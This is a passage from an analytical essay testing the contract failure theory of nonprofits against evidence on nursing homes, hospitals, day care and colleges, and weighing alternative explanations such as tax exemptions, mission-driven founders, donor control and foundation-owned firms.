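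The website figures may slightly understate how many nursing homes advertised their nonprofit status, because a ".org" address can signal it without the word "nonprofit". Participants in Aaker and colleagues' experiments formed opinions of an organization from its domain name alone, and Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, quotes the researchers' view that ".org" and ".com" immediately tell consumers which kind of organization they are dealing with. But anyone can register a ".org" address, so it doesn't protect customers from for-profit firms posing as nonprofits. Web addresses also don't explain why nonprofit status was almost never mentioned in the yellow pages.

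### Whether customers choose nonprofits

Taylor and colleagues asked people whether a hospital's ownership had ever been relevant to where they sought care. Twenty-nine percent said yes. Of these, 54 percent preferred public hospitals, 30 percent nonprofits and 17 percent for-profits. So only about one respondent in twelve had considered ownership and preferred a nonprofit.

Among respondents with the lowest health literacy, who always needed help understanding written medical information, 75 percent said ownership mattered, compared with 18 percent of those with the highest. Contract failure theory would predict this, since people who cannot judge care have the most use for another source of reassurance. But people who found the survey hard to follow may simply have been more inclined to answer yes.

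People's choices may differ from their survey answers. In *An Examination of the Presence of Ownership Effects in Mixed Markets*, Ballou (2002) used market shares instead of opinions. He studied about 300 Wisconsin nursing homes a year from 1984 to 1995 and counted only residents who paid for themselves, because homes could turn away people on Medicaid. If a home had more of these residents than its price, staffing, inspection record, size and location predicted, he inferred that families liked something else about it.

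Nonprofit homes had more self-paying residents than for-profit homes. The average home in the data cared for 19 percent of its county's self-paying residents. The table shows the difference in this share, in percentage points, between each type of home and a comparable for-profit. The first estimates assume that families could enter whichever home they liked. The second account for differences in how many beds each home had and how often beds became free.

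| Type of home | Assuming free choice | Allowing for available beds |
|---|---|---|
| Religious nonprofit | 8.1 points higher | 4.8 points higher |
| Secular nonprofit | 5.3 points higher | 3.3 points higher |
| Government | 11.2 points lower | 2.6 points lower |

Ballou concluded that ownership matters to consumers, because people who didn't know or care about it would choose at random among otherwise similar homes. That inference is too strong, because his data included the number of nurses and the violations that inspectors found, but not the food, the building or the kindness of the staff. Families who visited several homes may have liked the nonprofit ones better without learning that they were nonprofit.

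The preference for secular nonprofits can be read in the same two ways. Ballou notes that St. Mary's is obviously religious, but nobody can tell from the names whether Whispering Pines or Whispering Oaks is the nonprofit. He concluded from the preference that families recognized secular nonprofits anyway. But families may have been responding to what they saw on their visits, in which case the names would not matter.

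Government homes also complicate the theory. They cannot pay out profits either, so families looking for that protection should have favored them too. Ballou thought it more plausible that government homes served as a safety net for people on Medicaid and spent less on things that self-paying residents value. He acknowledged that the preference for nonprofits might likewise reflect a different service rather than greater trust.

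Chou found that nonprofit homes gave better care to residents without family to monitor it. But Malani and David observe that these residents, who had the most to gain from nonprofit homes, did not appear to seek them out.

### Whether nonprofits can charge more

*Asymmetric Information and the Not-for-Profit Sector* (Philipson 2000) uses prices to test the theory. If two nursing homes looked equally good and charged the same, but families knew that one was nonprofit and trusted it more, every family would choose the nonprofit. The other home could fill its beds only by charging less. So if both kinds of home survive, the nonprofit must charge more than a for-profit that looks just as good. If families don't care about ownership, the two should charge the same.

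He used national surveys of nursing homes from 1985 and 1995, which recorded what residents paid when the government did not cover their care. Nonprofits appeared to charge more. In 1985 a day of skilled nursing, the most intensive kind of care, cost an average of $70 in a nonprofit and $64 in a for-profit. In 1995 the averages were $137 and $124.

But nonprofits also had more staff and higher costs. After Philipson adjusted for staffing, services, size and the rates that public programs paid, the 1985 premium reversed. For-profit homes charged 6 percent more for skilled care, 7 percent more for intermediate care and 27 percent more for residential care, the least intensive kind. For 1995 he concluded that neither type of home charged a premium. (His table shows for-profits charging 17 percent more for skilled care that year, but the figure repeats one from another row and is probably a misprint.)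 After all the adjustments, he found no significant nonprofit premium for any kind of care in either year.

This is evidence against the theory, though Philipson called it suggestive, not conclusive. He measured quality mainly by the share of about twenty listed services, such as physical therapy or dental care, that a home offered. The economist Judith Hellerstein, who commented on the chapter, thought families might also value less formal services that such a list would miss. If so, for-profit homes could have charged more because they were better in ways that families could see but the survey did not record.

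Regulation is a larger problem for Philipson's argument, which depends on families being able to switch to whichever home offers the better deal. In many states, nobody could build or expand a nursing home without official permission, and homes were about 95 percent full. A family that preferred a nonprofit might have had to take whatever bed was free, at whatever price the owner asked. A for-profit home could then charge more than its rivals without losing its residents. Public programs also set the rates for well over half of all days of care, so the prices in the test covered only a minority of days.

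Philipson compared homes in cities, which have more rivals, with homes in rural areas to check whether weak competition explained his results. He wrote that the for-profit premium seemed larger in cities, but in his table it is smaller there in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by statistically insignificant amounts. That is consistent with for-profit homes charging more where families had fewer alternatives.

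William Vogt, another commentator, pointed out that a nonprofit may choose to charge less than families would pay. If its managers want to serve more people, they will set a lower price than a for-profit home with the same costs and quality. In the running example, buyers would pay a trusted nonprofit 100, but it might charge 70 because its founder cares about access. A researcher would then see a premium of only 10 over the for-profit price of 60, even though buyers valued trust at 40.

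More recent prices fit the theory better. Huang, Hirth and colleagues (2019) collected nursing home prices from eight states for 2005 to 2010 and found that nonprofits charged more than for-profits. According to a Medical Xpress report on the study, *Nursing home care cost significantly outpaces general inflation and medical care prices* (2019), nonprofit chains charged about $4,160, or 6.2 percent, more a year than for-profit chains. Prices at independent nonprofit and for-profit homes did not differ significantly.

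The theory does not obviously predict a premium for chains only, because the ban on paying out profits applies to independent nonprofits too. Perhaps families recognize a large nonprofit chain more easily than a single home. But they may also be paying for better care that they can see. The Center for Retirement Research's *Nursing Homes*, a summary of the same study, notes that nonprofit chains have been shown to provide higher quality, and that nonprofits attract a disproportionate number of people who pay for themselves.

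### Whether a few informed buyers are enough

A defender of the theory can reply that most customers need not know or care about nonprofit status, as long as some do. Similarly, in shops with posted prices, a few careful shoppers can often keep the price of milk down for everyone, because all customers pay the same price.

Nonprofit status helps a founder less when fewer customers know about it. Suppose that buyers in the running example who do not know a seller's status expect the worst and pay 60. Honest service costs 60, so the nonprofit founder earns nothing from these buyers, but she nets 20 from each buyer who knows her firm is a nonprofit and trusts it. A for-profit founder nets 8 from every buyer. If both draw on the same pool of customers, the nonprofit founder earns more only when over 40 percent of them know her firm's status.

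A smaller share of informed buyers is enough if they seek out nonprofits and fill them. This could happen with nursing homes, where nonprofits have about a quarter of private provision and so need only about a quarter of families. It is much less plausible for hospitals, because most are nonprofit but only one person in twelve has considered ownership and prefers a nonprofit. It also does not fit Mauser's day care centers well, since far more than 14 percent of parents should have said that nonprofit status was an important reason for their choice if informed parents had filled those centers.

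The survey by Taylor and colleagues offers little evidence that doctors and other professionals know more about hospital ownership than their patients do. People who worked in health care were much more likely than others to say that ownership was relevant (61 percent against 25 percent). But they were slightly worse at identifying the status of nationally known hospitals, and not significantly better with local ones. The group included receptionists and administrators as well as doctors, so physicians who refer patients may know more.

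Even if doctors were well informed, this would not necessarily support the theory, because a doctor who sends patients to a hospital every week learns how it treats them and can recommend it on that basis, whoever owns it. Nonprofit status helps a referrer only if she knows a provider's legal form but not the quality of its care. A social worker who has to place a patient in an unfamiliar nursing home may be in that position.

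Donors are the group most likely to know whether an organization is a nonprofit and to care. American donors who want a tax deduction have a reason to check whether an organization is a charity. In an experiment described in Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), researchers asked people to give money to an organization supporting literacy and education. People told it was a for-profit social venture gave 40 percent less than those told it was a nonprofit. The mission was the same, so the difference came from the legal form or from what people associated with it.

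Gifts can sustain a commercial nonprofit even if its customers don't know it is a nonprofit. If donors gave the nonprofit in the example 20 per customer, its founder could charge uninformed buyers 60, cover the cost of honest service and net 10 in perks, slightly more than a for-profit founder's 8. This works only where gifts are large relative to sales. A day care center that relies on fees would need parents to value its nonprofit status.

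## What happens when customers get better information

If nonprofit status matters because buyers cannot judge quality, it should matter less once they can. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* includes this among its objections, arguing that other remedies for buyers' ignorance reduce demand for the nonprofit form. Governments sometimes release information about quality suddenly, which lets researchers test the prediction by comparing the market before and after.

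In the running example, a for-profit founder who can prove honest service for a fee of 5 nets 35, while the nonprofit founder nets 20. Liability and regulation can have the same effect without proving quality in every case. Cutting corners gains the for-profit founder only 8 after subtracting her guilt, so a modest threat will stop her. If a cheated buyer could recover her loss of 40 in court, a chance of winning just above one in five would deter the founder. A regulator's fine would also deter her, which may be why the four-state childcare study found skimping on hidden care only in loosely regulated North Carolina.

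Reputation also depends on information. Few families choose a nursing home twice, but they can learn from other families' experience if somebody publishes how each home treats its residents. The Swedish study *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers* cites an argument by Shleifer that the temptation to cut costs is strongest where competition is limited, customers cannot choose effectively and reputation is weak. It finds all three conditions in nursing care. Nursing homes are therefore a good place to look for an effect of better information, and most of the evidence comes from them.

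### Nonprofit homes that closed or switched

In *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, Jones, Propper and Smith (2017) tested the prediction using an increase in public information about American nursing homes that the homes did not cause. The nonprofit share of homes fell afterwards. Some nonprofits closed and others changed sector, and the lowest-quality nonprofits were the most likely to leave.

Contract failure theory predicts the fall in the nonprofit share, but allows two reasons for it. Honest founders may no longer need the nonprofit form because they can prove their quality without it, or impostors may no longer profit from it because buyers can identify them. In the example, the impostor who can extract 90 percent of a nonprofit's surplus nets 42 while buyers trust her. Once a rating exposes her, buyers pay 60 and she nets 6, so she would do better running an openly for-profit firm, which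 would net her 8.

The second explanation better fits the fact that low-quality nonprofits left first. An honest founder who could switch freely would gain even more, going from 20 to 35. But real founders cannot simply take a nonprofit's assets with them, so honest homes might stay nonprofit even after the status stopped being useful. Low-quality homes of any kind may also close when families learn about them, but this would reduce the nonprofit share only if nonprofits closed at a higher rate than for-profits.

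If impostors are the ones leaving, better information could eventually strengthen the nonprofit form even as the sector shrinks, because buyers would have more reason to trust the nonprofits that remain.

### How nonprofits responded to published scores

Better information also lets researchers test how nonprofit managers behave. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, began publishing comparable quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states, and that November it began doing so nationwide. Phone calls about nursing homes then more than doubled, and visits to the agency's web pages on nursing home quality rose tenfold.

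In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu compared 5,434 homes, 1,035 of them nonprofit, that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. The sample included homes inside and outside the pilot states, with some in each group inspected before April and some after. This let Lu separate the effect of publication from lasting differences between states and from nationwide trends.

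Homes improved on some of the published measures. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, for example, fell by about one percentage point, more than a fifth of its average. But inspectors found 1.2 more violations per visit, with the increase in areas the scores did not cover, such as residents' quality of life and the home's administration. Unpublished aspects of nursing care hardly changed, perhaps because some of the work that raises a published score improves other care too.

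Lu calls this "teaching to the test" and found that nonprofits did it as much as for-profits, with no significant difference between them on any measure, published or unpublished. Lu does not conclude that residents were worse off overall, since the published measures may have been the ones that mattered most for their health.

The result is hard to explain if nonprofit managers are purely altruistic. A manager who cares about her residents for their own sake has no obvious reason to move staff from unpublished to published aspects of care just because families can now see the scores. She might do so if she learned from the scores what residents need, but Lu doubts this, because managers should know more about their own homes than the government does.

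The result also fits poorly with contract failure. An honest nonprofit in the running example has cut no corners, so publishing scores should not change what it does. If quality can vary by degrees, a nonprofit may have some room to improve, but less than a for-profit, because it starts closer to full quality. It should also be slower than a for-profit to take staff away from work that nobody sees, but Lu found neither difference.

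But nonprofits still had fewer violations than for-profits overall. A limit on profit might raise the general level of hidden care without making managers indifferent to their scores, since a nonprofit home also has to fill its beds. Lu thinks the best explanation is the economist Joseph Newhouse's model, in which a nonprofit tries to provide as much high-quality care as it can without losing money. Such a home would shift its effort toward whatever families notice. It should also attract more residents, but Lu found only a small, statistically insignificant increase in days of care.

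Donations appear to have strengthened the shift. After publication, each additional percentage point of revenue from gifts was associated with about 0.4 more violations per inspection, compared with an average of 5.6. One possible reason is that managers use good scores to impress donors, who are even less able than families to check what the scores don't measure. However, only 542 of the nonprofits reported their donations, and Lu treats this finding as suggestive.

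Lu also looked for a rise in the for-profit share of the market after publication and found none, which seems to contradict Jones and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because homes take time to close or change sector and Lu's main data end five months after the pilot began. But the evidence for substitution still comes largely from one study.

### Why a good score may not mean good care

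The government launched its website for comparing nursing homes in 1998. Since 2008 it has also rated each home from one to five stars on inspections, staffing and quality measures, and overall. All of these sources have weaknesses.

Inspectors visit nursing homes every 9 to 15 months, so managers can often guess when they are coming. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that homes increase staffing and improve care for the inspection, and that nearly all of the improvement disappears immediately afterwards. Families can still use inspection ratings to predict which homes are better, but not to learn what care is usually like between inspections.

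Some of the quality measures come from the nursing homes' own records. In *The Quality Measures Domain in Nursing Home Compare*, Konetzka, Davila and colleagues report that the share of residents with bad outcomes fell sharply after the government began publishing it. They question the scores of homes that report good results but do badly on inspections. These homes may have improved their record-keeping more than their care.

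Even accurate scores have to be combined into a rating, and people disagree about which scores matter most. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings*, ranked 10,676 nursing homes by the official stars, which reflect experts' opinions, and again by consumers' own values. Only about half the homes ranked similarly on both. Phillips, Hawes and colleagues (2007), in *Where should Momma go?*, argued that ratings are better at identifying bad homes than good ones. A home that fails at something basic is a poor choice for almost anyone, but the best home for a person with dementia may not be the best for someone recovering from a broken hip.

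### Whether families use the ratings

A rating can replace trust only if buyers act on it. Suppose some buyers in the running example check a rating and pay 100 for honest service, while the rest expect the worst and pay 60. A for-profit founder who serves honestly earns 40 from each buyer who checks and nothing from the others. She does better than a nonprofit that everyone trusts only if more than half of buyers check. If fewer than a fifth check, she earns more by cutting corners, which nets her 8 per buyer.

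*Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers* (Cheng 2025) estimates how strongly Californians respond to the quality of nursing homes, measured by deaths after adjusting for how ill residents were on arrival. Residents of a home one standard deviation better than another are 2 percentage points less likely to die there within 90 days, a reduction of 27 percent from the average. Yet on average, residents' choices hardly depended on quality. Younger, better-educated and less cognitively impaired residents responded more, as did those whose main language was English.

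Star ratings made potential residents only a little more responsive to quality, and mostly those who were already relatively responsive. Cheng nevertheless estimates that the ratings reduced deaths by 3 percent, mainly because homes invested in better care. Owners evidently respond to ratings even when most of their customers don't read them. The largest improvements came at low-quality homes whose potential residents had become more responsive to quality, a pattern Cheng thinks fits a profit motive better than professional pride.

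Low-quality homes also became more selective about whom they admitted. They may have been trying to look like better homes. Ratings do not fully adjust for how ill residents are, so a home can raise its score without improving its care by turning away sicker applicants.

Hospital staff usually give departing patients a long list of nursing homes in no particular order. Cheng's simulations suggest that giving them a short list ranked by quality instead would produce about five or six times the benefit of the star ratings.

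These results make it harder to say why the nonprofit share fell in the study by Jones and colleagues. If most families barely respond to quality, ratings cannot have replaced much of their trust in nonprofits. A small group of attentive families may have been enough to change which form was worth choosing, or the nonprofits that left may have been in trouble for other reasons.

A survey of nursing home customers, *Does Ownership Matter in the Selection of Service Providers?*, casts further doubt on simple substitution. In Hirth's model, informed families choose for-profit homes because they do not need the protection of nonprofit status. In the survey, people who searched in more depth were more likely to choose nonprofits, as were better-educated people. Careful searchers may have noticed that nonprofit homes gave better care, in which case more information would help nonprofits. Income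 may also explain the pattern, since better-educated families tend to have more money. Neither explanation predicts the survey's finding that people who used ownership status in their search were more likely to choose for-profits.

### College rankings

Hansmann thought parents might rely on a college's nonprofit status because education is too complex for them to judge. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), Hwang and Lund reply that rankings and advisory services now describe colleges in detail, so contract failure alone can hardly explain why nonprofit colleges succeed. They make the same point about hospitals and nursing homes, which have their own ratings and accreditation agencies.

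Parents certainly have more information now. But the argument holds only if rankings cover what parents could not judge before, and a detailed description of a college may still give them little idea of how much a particular student will learn there. Nursing homes also had published scores, and they neglected some of what the scores did not measure.

By Hwang and Lund's count, only about 700 of nearly 4,000 American colleges are for-profit. There would probably be more if rankings had solved the problem, because for-profit colleges could also use them to prove their quality. *Public and Nonprofit Higher Education as the Optimal Second‐Best* argues that for-profit colleges take advantage of students more often and more seriously than nonprofit ones do, because nothing stops their owners from taking the profits. If that is right, rankings have not made the limit on profit unnecessary, at least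 for the students for-profit colleges recruit.

Hwang and Lund are more convincing when they say that contract failure is not the whole explanation. An old college with a large endowment could remain nonprofit for centuries after parents had stopped needing the protection of nonprofit status, just as Hansmann's inefficient hospital could keep growing without investors. The survival of nonprofit colleges since rankings appeared is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

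### What certification can replace

Certification works best for qualities that change little after inspection. A diamond does not change after a laboratory grades it, and a nursing home's sprinklers and nurses' licenses change slowly. Buyers who trust the certifier to judge these qualities have little reason to care who owns the seller.

Certification can also work for some results that no single buyer could judge. Cheng, for example, used the records of thousands of residents to estimate differences in mortality. The harm has to be common enough to measure and hard to conceal, and the certifier has to adjust for how ill people were when they arrived. Otherwise, sellers can improve their results by choosing healthier customers.

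Certification is a poor substitute for trust when conduct varies from hour to hour, as with how patiently an aide feeds a confused resident or whether anyone makes the evening round. Inspectors see it only while they are there, and the home's records come from the people whose conduct is in doubt. Certification also works poorly for rare disasters, because a home that neglects fire safety may have the same spotless record as a careful one until there is a fire. Inspectors can check alarms and drills, but they can certify only the precautions that somebody has thought to put on the list.

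Partial certification can make the nonprofit form unattractive to founders while buyers still need the protection that a limit on profit might give them in the uncertified parts of the service. Suppose that a free and reliable rating covers half of the corners a founder could cut in the running example, and that the savings, the harm to buyers and the guilt are all split evenly between the two halves. A for-profit founder will then serve honestly in the half that buyers can check and cut corners in the other. Buyers pay her 80, the service costs her 50, and after guilt worth 6 she nets 24. The nonprofit founder serves honestly throughout and still nets only 20. The nonprofit founder loses her advantage once the rating covers more than three eighths of the corners, when buyers still have to take most of the service on trust.

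## Other explanations of where nonprofits are found

Contract failure can explain why hardly anyone runs a relief charity for profit. It does less to explain why most American hospitals are nonprofit even though few patients know it, or why public funding rules predict the mix of nonprofit and for-profit childcare centers better than parents' ignorance does. Economists and lawyers have offered several other explanations, and more than one can be right, because the reason someone starts a nonprofit may differ from the reason it survives.

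### Public goods that governments leave out

The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in the 1970s that nonprofits supply public goods that governments do not. A public good, such as basic research, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so firms struggle to sell it and governments usually fund it from taxes. But an elected government tends to provide about as much as the typical voter wants, and people who want more or something different have to pay for it together. Weisbrod and James Lee applied this argument to hospitals, expecting some of the unmet demand to "spill over into the voluntary sector" (quoted in Hwang and Lund).

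If Weisbrod was right, nonprofits should be most common where people disagree about what the government ought to provide. The economist Estelle James compared countries and found more private schooling, most of it nonprofit, in those with more religious diversity. Contract failure does not predict this, because religious diversity does not make schools harder to judge.

Weisbrod's theory does not explain why people who want more of a public good than the government provides pay a nonprofit instead of hiring a for-profit firm. Hansmann's answer was that they are donors who cannot check what their money buys, so the two theories complement each other for nonprofits funded by donations. Neither public goods nor unmet demand explains much about nursing homes and day care centers, which mostly sell a service to the people who use it.

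Lester Salamon, a scholar of the nonprofit sector, objected to both theories. If people only wanted protection from profit seekers, he argued, they would rely more on government agencies than on nonprofits. He thought voluntary groups usually act first and governments then make up for the groups' limits, often by funding them. Nonprofits and government spending should therefore grow together, whereas Weisbrod's theory suggests that nonprofits do best where governments do little. The nonprofit hospitals of Belgium and the Netherlands, where compulsory insurance pays for most care, fit Salamon's account better.

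### Tax exemptions and subsidies

A simpler explanation is that founders choose the nonprofit form to save tax. Suppose buyers in the running example can see exactly what they are getting. A for-profit founder can then serve honestly and net 40, while a nonprofit founder gets perks worth 20. An exemption from tax on profits makes up the difference only if the tax rate is above 50 percent. At lower rates, a selfish founder would need other advantages to choose the nonprofit form.

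When quality is hidden, a tax on profits can also discourage cheating. A 50 percent tax reduces the for-profit founder's gain from cutting corners from 20 to 10, which is less than the 12 she would lose through a guilty conscience or damaged reputation, so she behaves honestly, as the nonprofit founder does. High taxes on profit could thus reduce the need for nonprofits while making their exemption more valuable.

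Hansmann tested the tax explanation in 1987 by comparing American states. The nonprofit share of industries such as hospitals, nursing homes and private schools varied widely between states, and was significantly larger where exemption from state and local taxes was worth more. Parents and patients presumably find quality about as hard to judge in one state as in another, so contract failure alone cannot explain the pattern. However, states with more valuable exemptions may also differ from others in ways he could not measure.

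It is less clear which tax breaks matter most. Malani and Posner (2007), in *The Case for For-Profit Charities*, warn against overrating the exemption from income tax, because a for-profit firm that spends its whole surplus on the business has no profit to tax. That is true if it spends the surplus on salaries, but a firm saving for a new building would normally pay tax on what it saves. Malani and Posner consider the tax deduction for donors more important.

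Malani and Posner's main objection is that American law offers these tax benefits only to organizations that give up the right to distribute profits. They imagine an entrepreneur who raises $10 million for clean water in Africa, develops a filter for $8 million and wants to keep the other $2 million. Donors might accept this if it attracted a more talented founder, but the law would deny them the deduction. Malani and Posner find no good reason to limit the tax break to nonprofits and would extend it to for-profit charities.

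The present rule makes contract failure harder to test, because a donor who prefers a nonprofit may want protection from profit seekers or may just want the deduction. But taxes cannot fully explain where nonprofits are found. Shaviro points out that nonprofits already concentrated on charitable and public-spirited work before the income tax gave them a reason to. Tax relief also does not explain Chou's finding about nursing home residents whom nobody visits.

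### Founders who care about the service

Perhaps people start nonprofits because they want the service to exist. In Newhouse's 1970 model, managers care about the service in this way, so a nonprofit hospital will tend to spend more on quality than patients would choose to pay for. Lu used this model to explain how nursing homes responded to published scores.

The economists Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson later worked out that founders like this, who value output for its own sake, compete like firms with lower costs. If honest service still costs 60, buyers can see its quality, and anyone who runs a center could earn 8 per customer doing something else, a profit seeker has to charge at least 68. A founder who gets as much satisfaction from serving a family as she would from 8 in cash can charge 60 and be just as well off. She also loses nothing by promising not to take profits, since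 she did not plan to take any, and the promise brings her tax relief and deductible gifts.

There are only so many people like her, and once they have opened all the centers they can run, profit seekers supply the rest and most of any later growth. Hansmann's comparison of states fits this prediction, since nonprofits had smaller shares where demand had risen quickly. The growth of for-profit childcare in Australia fits it too. But nonprofits' trouble raising money would produce the same pattern, even if their founders cared only about perks.

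The theory explains why very few garages are nonprofit even though car repair has hidden quality, which contract failure does not explain. Few people would give up income to replace brake pads, though many would do so to look after the dying. Shaviro observes that nonprofits usually work in fields with an aura of virtue, and criticizes Hansmann for concentrating on the limit on profit and paying little attention to this.

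It also offers another reading of Chou's finding, which is the best evidence for contract failure. Nonprofit homes may have done better for unmonitored residents because their managers were less tempted to skimp, or because those managers cared more about residents and looked after them whether or not anyone was watching. If the second explanation is right, nonprofit status helps families only as a clue to what kind of person runs the home, and forcing an ordinary owner to become nonprofit would do much less for the residents.

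### Workers who want their effort to reach the customer

The economist Patrick Francois applied the problem of trust to employees instead of customers. Suppose a nursing home aide is willing to stay an extra half hour without pay because she cares about the residents. In a for-profit home, the owner can respond by scheduling fewer paid hours and keeping the savings. Her unpaid work then benefits the owner instead of the residents, who get the same care as before, so she will go home on time if she expects this.

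The limit on profit can solve the aide's problem just as it solves the customer's. Suppose that cutting the paid hours saves 6, and that whoever runs the home would feel as bad about it as about losing 4. A for-profit owner would make the cut, but a nonprofit manager, who values the savings at only 3, would not. The aide's extra work then benefits the residents, which gives her a reason to do it. In this version of contract failure, families can benefit from the nonprofit form even if they have never heard of it.

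That would get around much of the evidence on customers' ignorance, if employees know more than customers do. The survey by Taylor and colleagues suggests that hospital employees know the legal form no better than anyone else. But even without knowing the legal form, an aide can notice that management cuts a shift whenever staff volunteer to help.

In a 2005 article, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modeled organizations and workers that care about particular missions. An organization whose workers share its mission needs smaller bonuses to get the same effort, so both sides gain by finding a good match. This can also happen in a for-profit firm, so the theory is better at explaining why a hospice might pay flat salaries than why it would have no owners.

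The labor economist Laura Leete used the 1990 American census to test whether workers accept lower wages at nonprofits, as they might if they value the mission. When she compared people in the same detailed occupations and industries, she found no general difference in pay between nonprofit and for-profit employers. Nonprofits paid less in some industries and more in others.

This does not refute Francois's theory, in which workers donate effort and need not accept lower pay. Better evidence for his theory comes from unpaid overtime in Britain. Paul Gregg and colleagues reported in 2011 that nonprofit employees were more likely to work unpaid overtime than employees of for-profit firms, after adjusting for differences between the people and their jobs. They also found some signs that people willing to donate their time choose to work for nonprofits. The difference may therefore be due more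 to which workers nonprofits attract than to any effect nonprofits have on their workers' generosity.

### Donors, customers and who has control

Hansmann treated donors and customers alike, so on his definition someone who gives to CARE, a student who pays tuition and a member who pays dues to a trade association all face the same problem. In 1982 the law professor Ira Ellman, who had helped to draft California's new nonprofit code, argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that this was a serious mistake. Ellman thought that contract failure partly explains nonprofits that serve donors, but that nonprofits that serve their own paying members, which he called mutual benefit nonprofits, solve a different problem and need different rules.

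Much of the disagreement was about law reform. Hansmann wanted to extend the ban on dividends to every other way of extracting money, including excessive pay, deals between a nonprofit and its directors, and payouts when it closes. Charities already had to follow most of these rules under trust law, but they would have been a major change for clubs and trade associations. If the members of a tennis club sell the courts and share the proceeds, nobody has cheated them, because they are the customers and they made the decision. But if a famine charity shared out its assets among its directors, its donors would have good reason to feel cheated.

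Customers may want a nonprofit because they can control it. The economist Avner Ben-Ner argued in the 1980s that some customers or donors set up nonprofits to run the service themselves. He thought that being able to see the accounts and choose the managers protects them better than a rule about profits that outsiders have to enforce. If he is right, successful nonprofits should have customers or donors on their boards, and nonprofits should do best where these groups can organize easily.

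Credit unions seem to fit this pattern, as does Civica, a nonprofit that makes generic drugs and gets its funding from the hospital systems that buy from it. Hansmann thought in 1980 that nonprofit drug companies did not exist because buying a drug is a small, separate transaction and switching is easy. But a hospital that fears shortages has a reason to want some control over its supplier, even if it can judge the quality of the drugs.

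Control by donors can also harm a nonprofit. Hwang and Lund describe how the University of Alabama returned $21.5 million to its largest donor, who had reportedly tried to influence hiring at the law school that bore his name and asked to sit in on classes. They call the harm from such interference "donor principal costs". An organization without shareholders may therefore still answer to people whose interests differ from its customers'.

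Neither Ellman's nor Ben-Ner's explanation fits the most important commercial nonprofits. Patients rarely control hospitals, and residents rarely control nursing homes, so they lack the protection that control would give them. Some would be too ill to use it anyway. These organizations typically have boards that choose their own successors, and they get most of their income from sales. Evidence that customers seldom know a provider's legal form supports Ellman's view that donors are the ones who rely on it. But that evidence does not explain what problem a nonprofit nursing home solves if residents neither run it nor pay for it with gifts.

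### Slow exit

The nonprofit form may persist where it no longer solves any problem. Hansmann's nonprofit hospital with a 3 percent return could keep growing because it had no shareholders who might move their money elsewhere. If this is common, nonprofits should be found mostly in old, slow-growing industries and should survive bad times that drive other firms out.

Nonprofit hospitals in the United States close less often than for-profit ones. Hwang and Lund cite research by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios showing that about 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals close each year. The rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower, or around 0.2 percent. Over several decades, that difference alone could give nonprofits a large share of the surviving hospitals.

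Closure rates do not show whether keeping a hospital open is a benefit, as it can be in a town with only one, or a waste of money, as it can be in a town with three. Slow exit also does not explain how the hospitals began, and it is hard to reconcile with the study by Jones and colleagues, in which low-quality nonprofit nursing homes left the market after better information appeared.

### Purpose in place of shareholders

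Economists usually expect shareholders to keep managers honest and efficient by voting out bad directors and tying pay to the share price. In a December 2025 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can also help keep managers honest and efficient. They doubt that firms without shareholders survive merely through inertia.

First, it helps managers decide. Managers of an ordinary company have to weigh this year's profit against later growth, and "maximize shareholder value" does not settle how. Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, says its purpose is to save the planet, so its chief executive could expand repairs and sales of used clothing while openly accepting that they would reduce sales of new products.

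Purpose can also motivate staff. Hwang and Lund cite psychological research suggesting that rewards such as bonuses can weaken people's own desire to do good work. They also cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which found better financial results where employees had a clear sense of purpose. But that study measured stock performance, so its firms had shareholders, and it doesn't show that a company needs to be nonprofit to have a purpose. Hwang and Lund argue that staff have to believe in the purpose, and that a company is easier to believe if it cannot pay out its profits. They also expect such companies to save on wages, but Leete's census results offer little support for this.

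Finally, Hwang and Lund argue that employees will defend the purpose when managers or directors stray from it. Their main example is the AI company OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. About 730 of its 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Hwang and Lund interpret this as staff correcting a misguided board. However, the company's structure allowed employees to hold equity, so they also had money at stake. Employees at an ordinary company might have done the same to protect the value of their shares. The board believed it was defending the mission, and one director said that destroying the company could be consistent with that mission.

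A firm without shareholders may have other advantages, because it can keep its profits in the business and its managers can plan for the long term without fearing a takeover. Hwang and Lund conclude that a pure nonprofit suits low-margin services such as schools and hospitals, which can manage with loans and gifts, and that businesses with high margins and heavy research costs do better with a nonprofit in control and investors supplying capital. They do not claim that nonprofits are generally more efficient. Keeping profits in the business also has a cost, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere, and managers may waste it.

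Their strongest evidence against contract failure is a group of nonprofit-controlled companies whose products buyers can easily judge without relying on a nonprofit owner. Nonprofit foundations control Carlsberg, the brewer, and IKEA, the furniture company. Another foundation owns 99.9 percent of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and a trust holds most of the votes in Hershey, the candy company.

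Some of their other examples are less damaging to the theory. They list the egg company Vital Farms among businesses whose products consumers can easily evaluate, but a shopper cannot tell from an egg whether the hen lived on pasture. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company owned by a foundation, inspects ships that insurers and cargo owners rely on but have not examined themselves. A customer can judge a Patagonia jacket, but she can't easily check what happens to the money the company promises to environmental causes. To that extent she is a donor, and she has a donor's reasons to prefer a seller that cannot keep the money for itself.

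### Foundation-owned firms

Unlike the nonprofits in the earlier sections, Carlsberg and companies like it are for-profit and may pay dividends to outside shareholders. Their distinguishing feature is a control constraint, which gives power over the company to people with no stake in its profits. Several AI developers, including Anthropic, have adopted versions of this arrangement.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Typically, a founder nearing retirement irrevocably gives his shares to a foundation. Its directors usually choose their own successors and receive a fixed fee, so nobody can remove them and they earn nothing extra when the company does well. Earlier studies had found these companies about as profitable, on average, as comparable companies with ordinary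 owners, although standard theory would predict waste.

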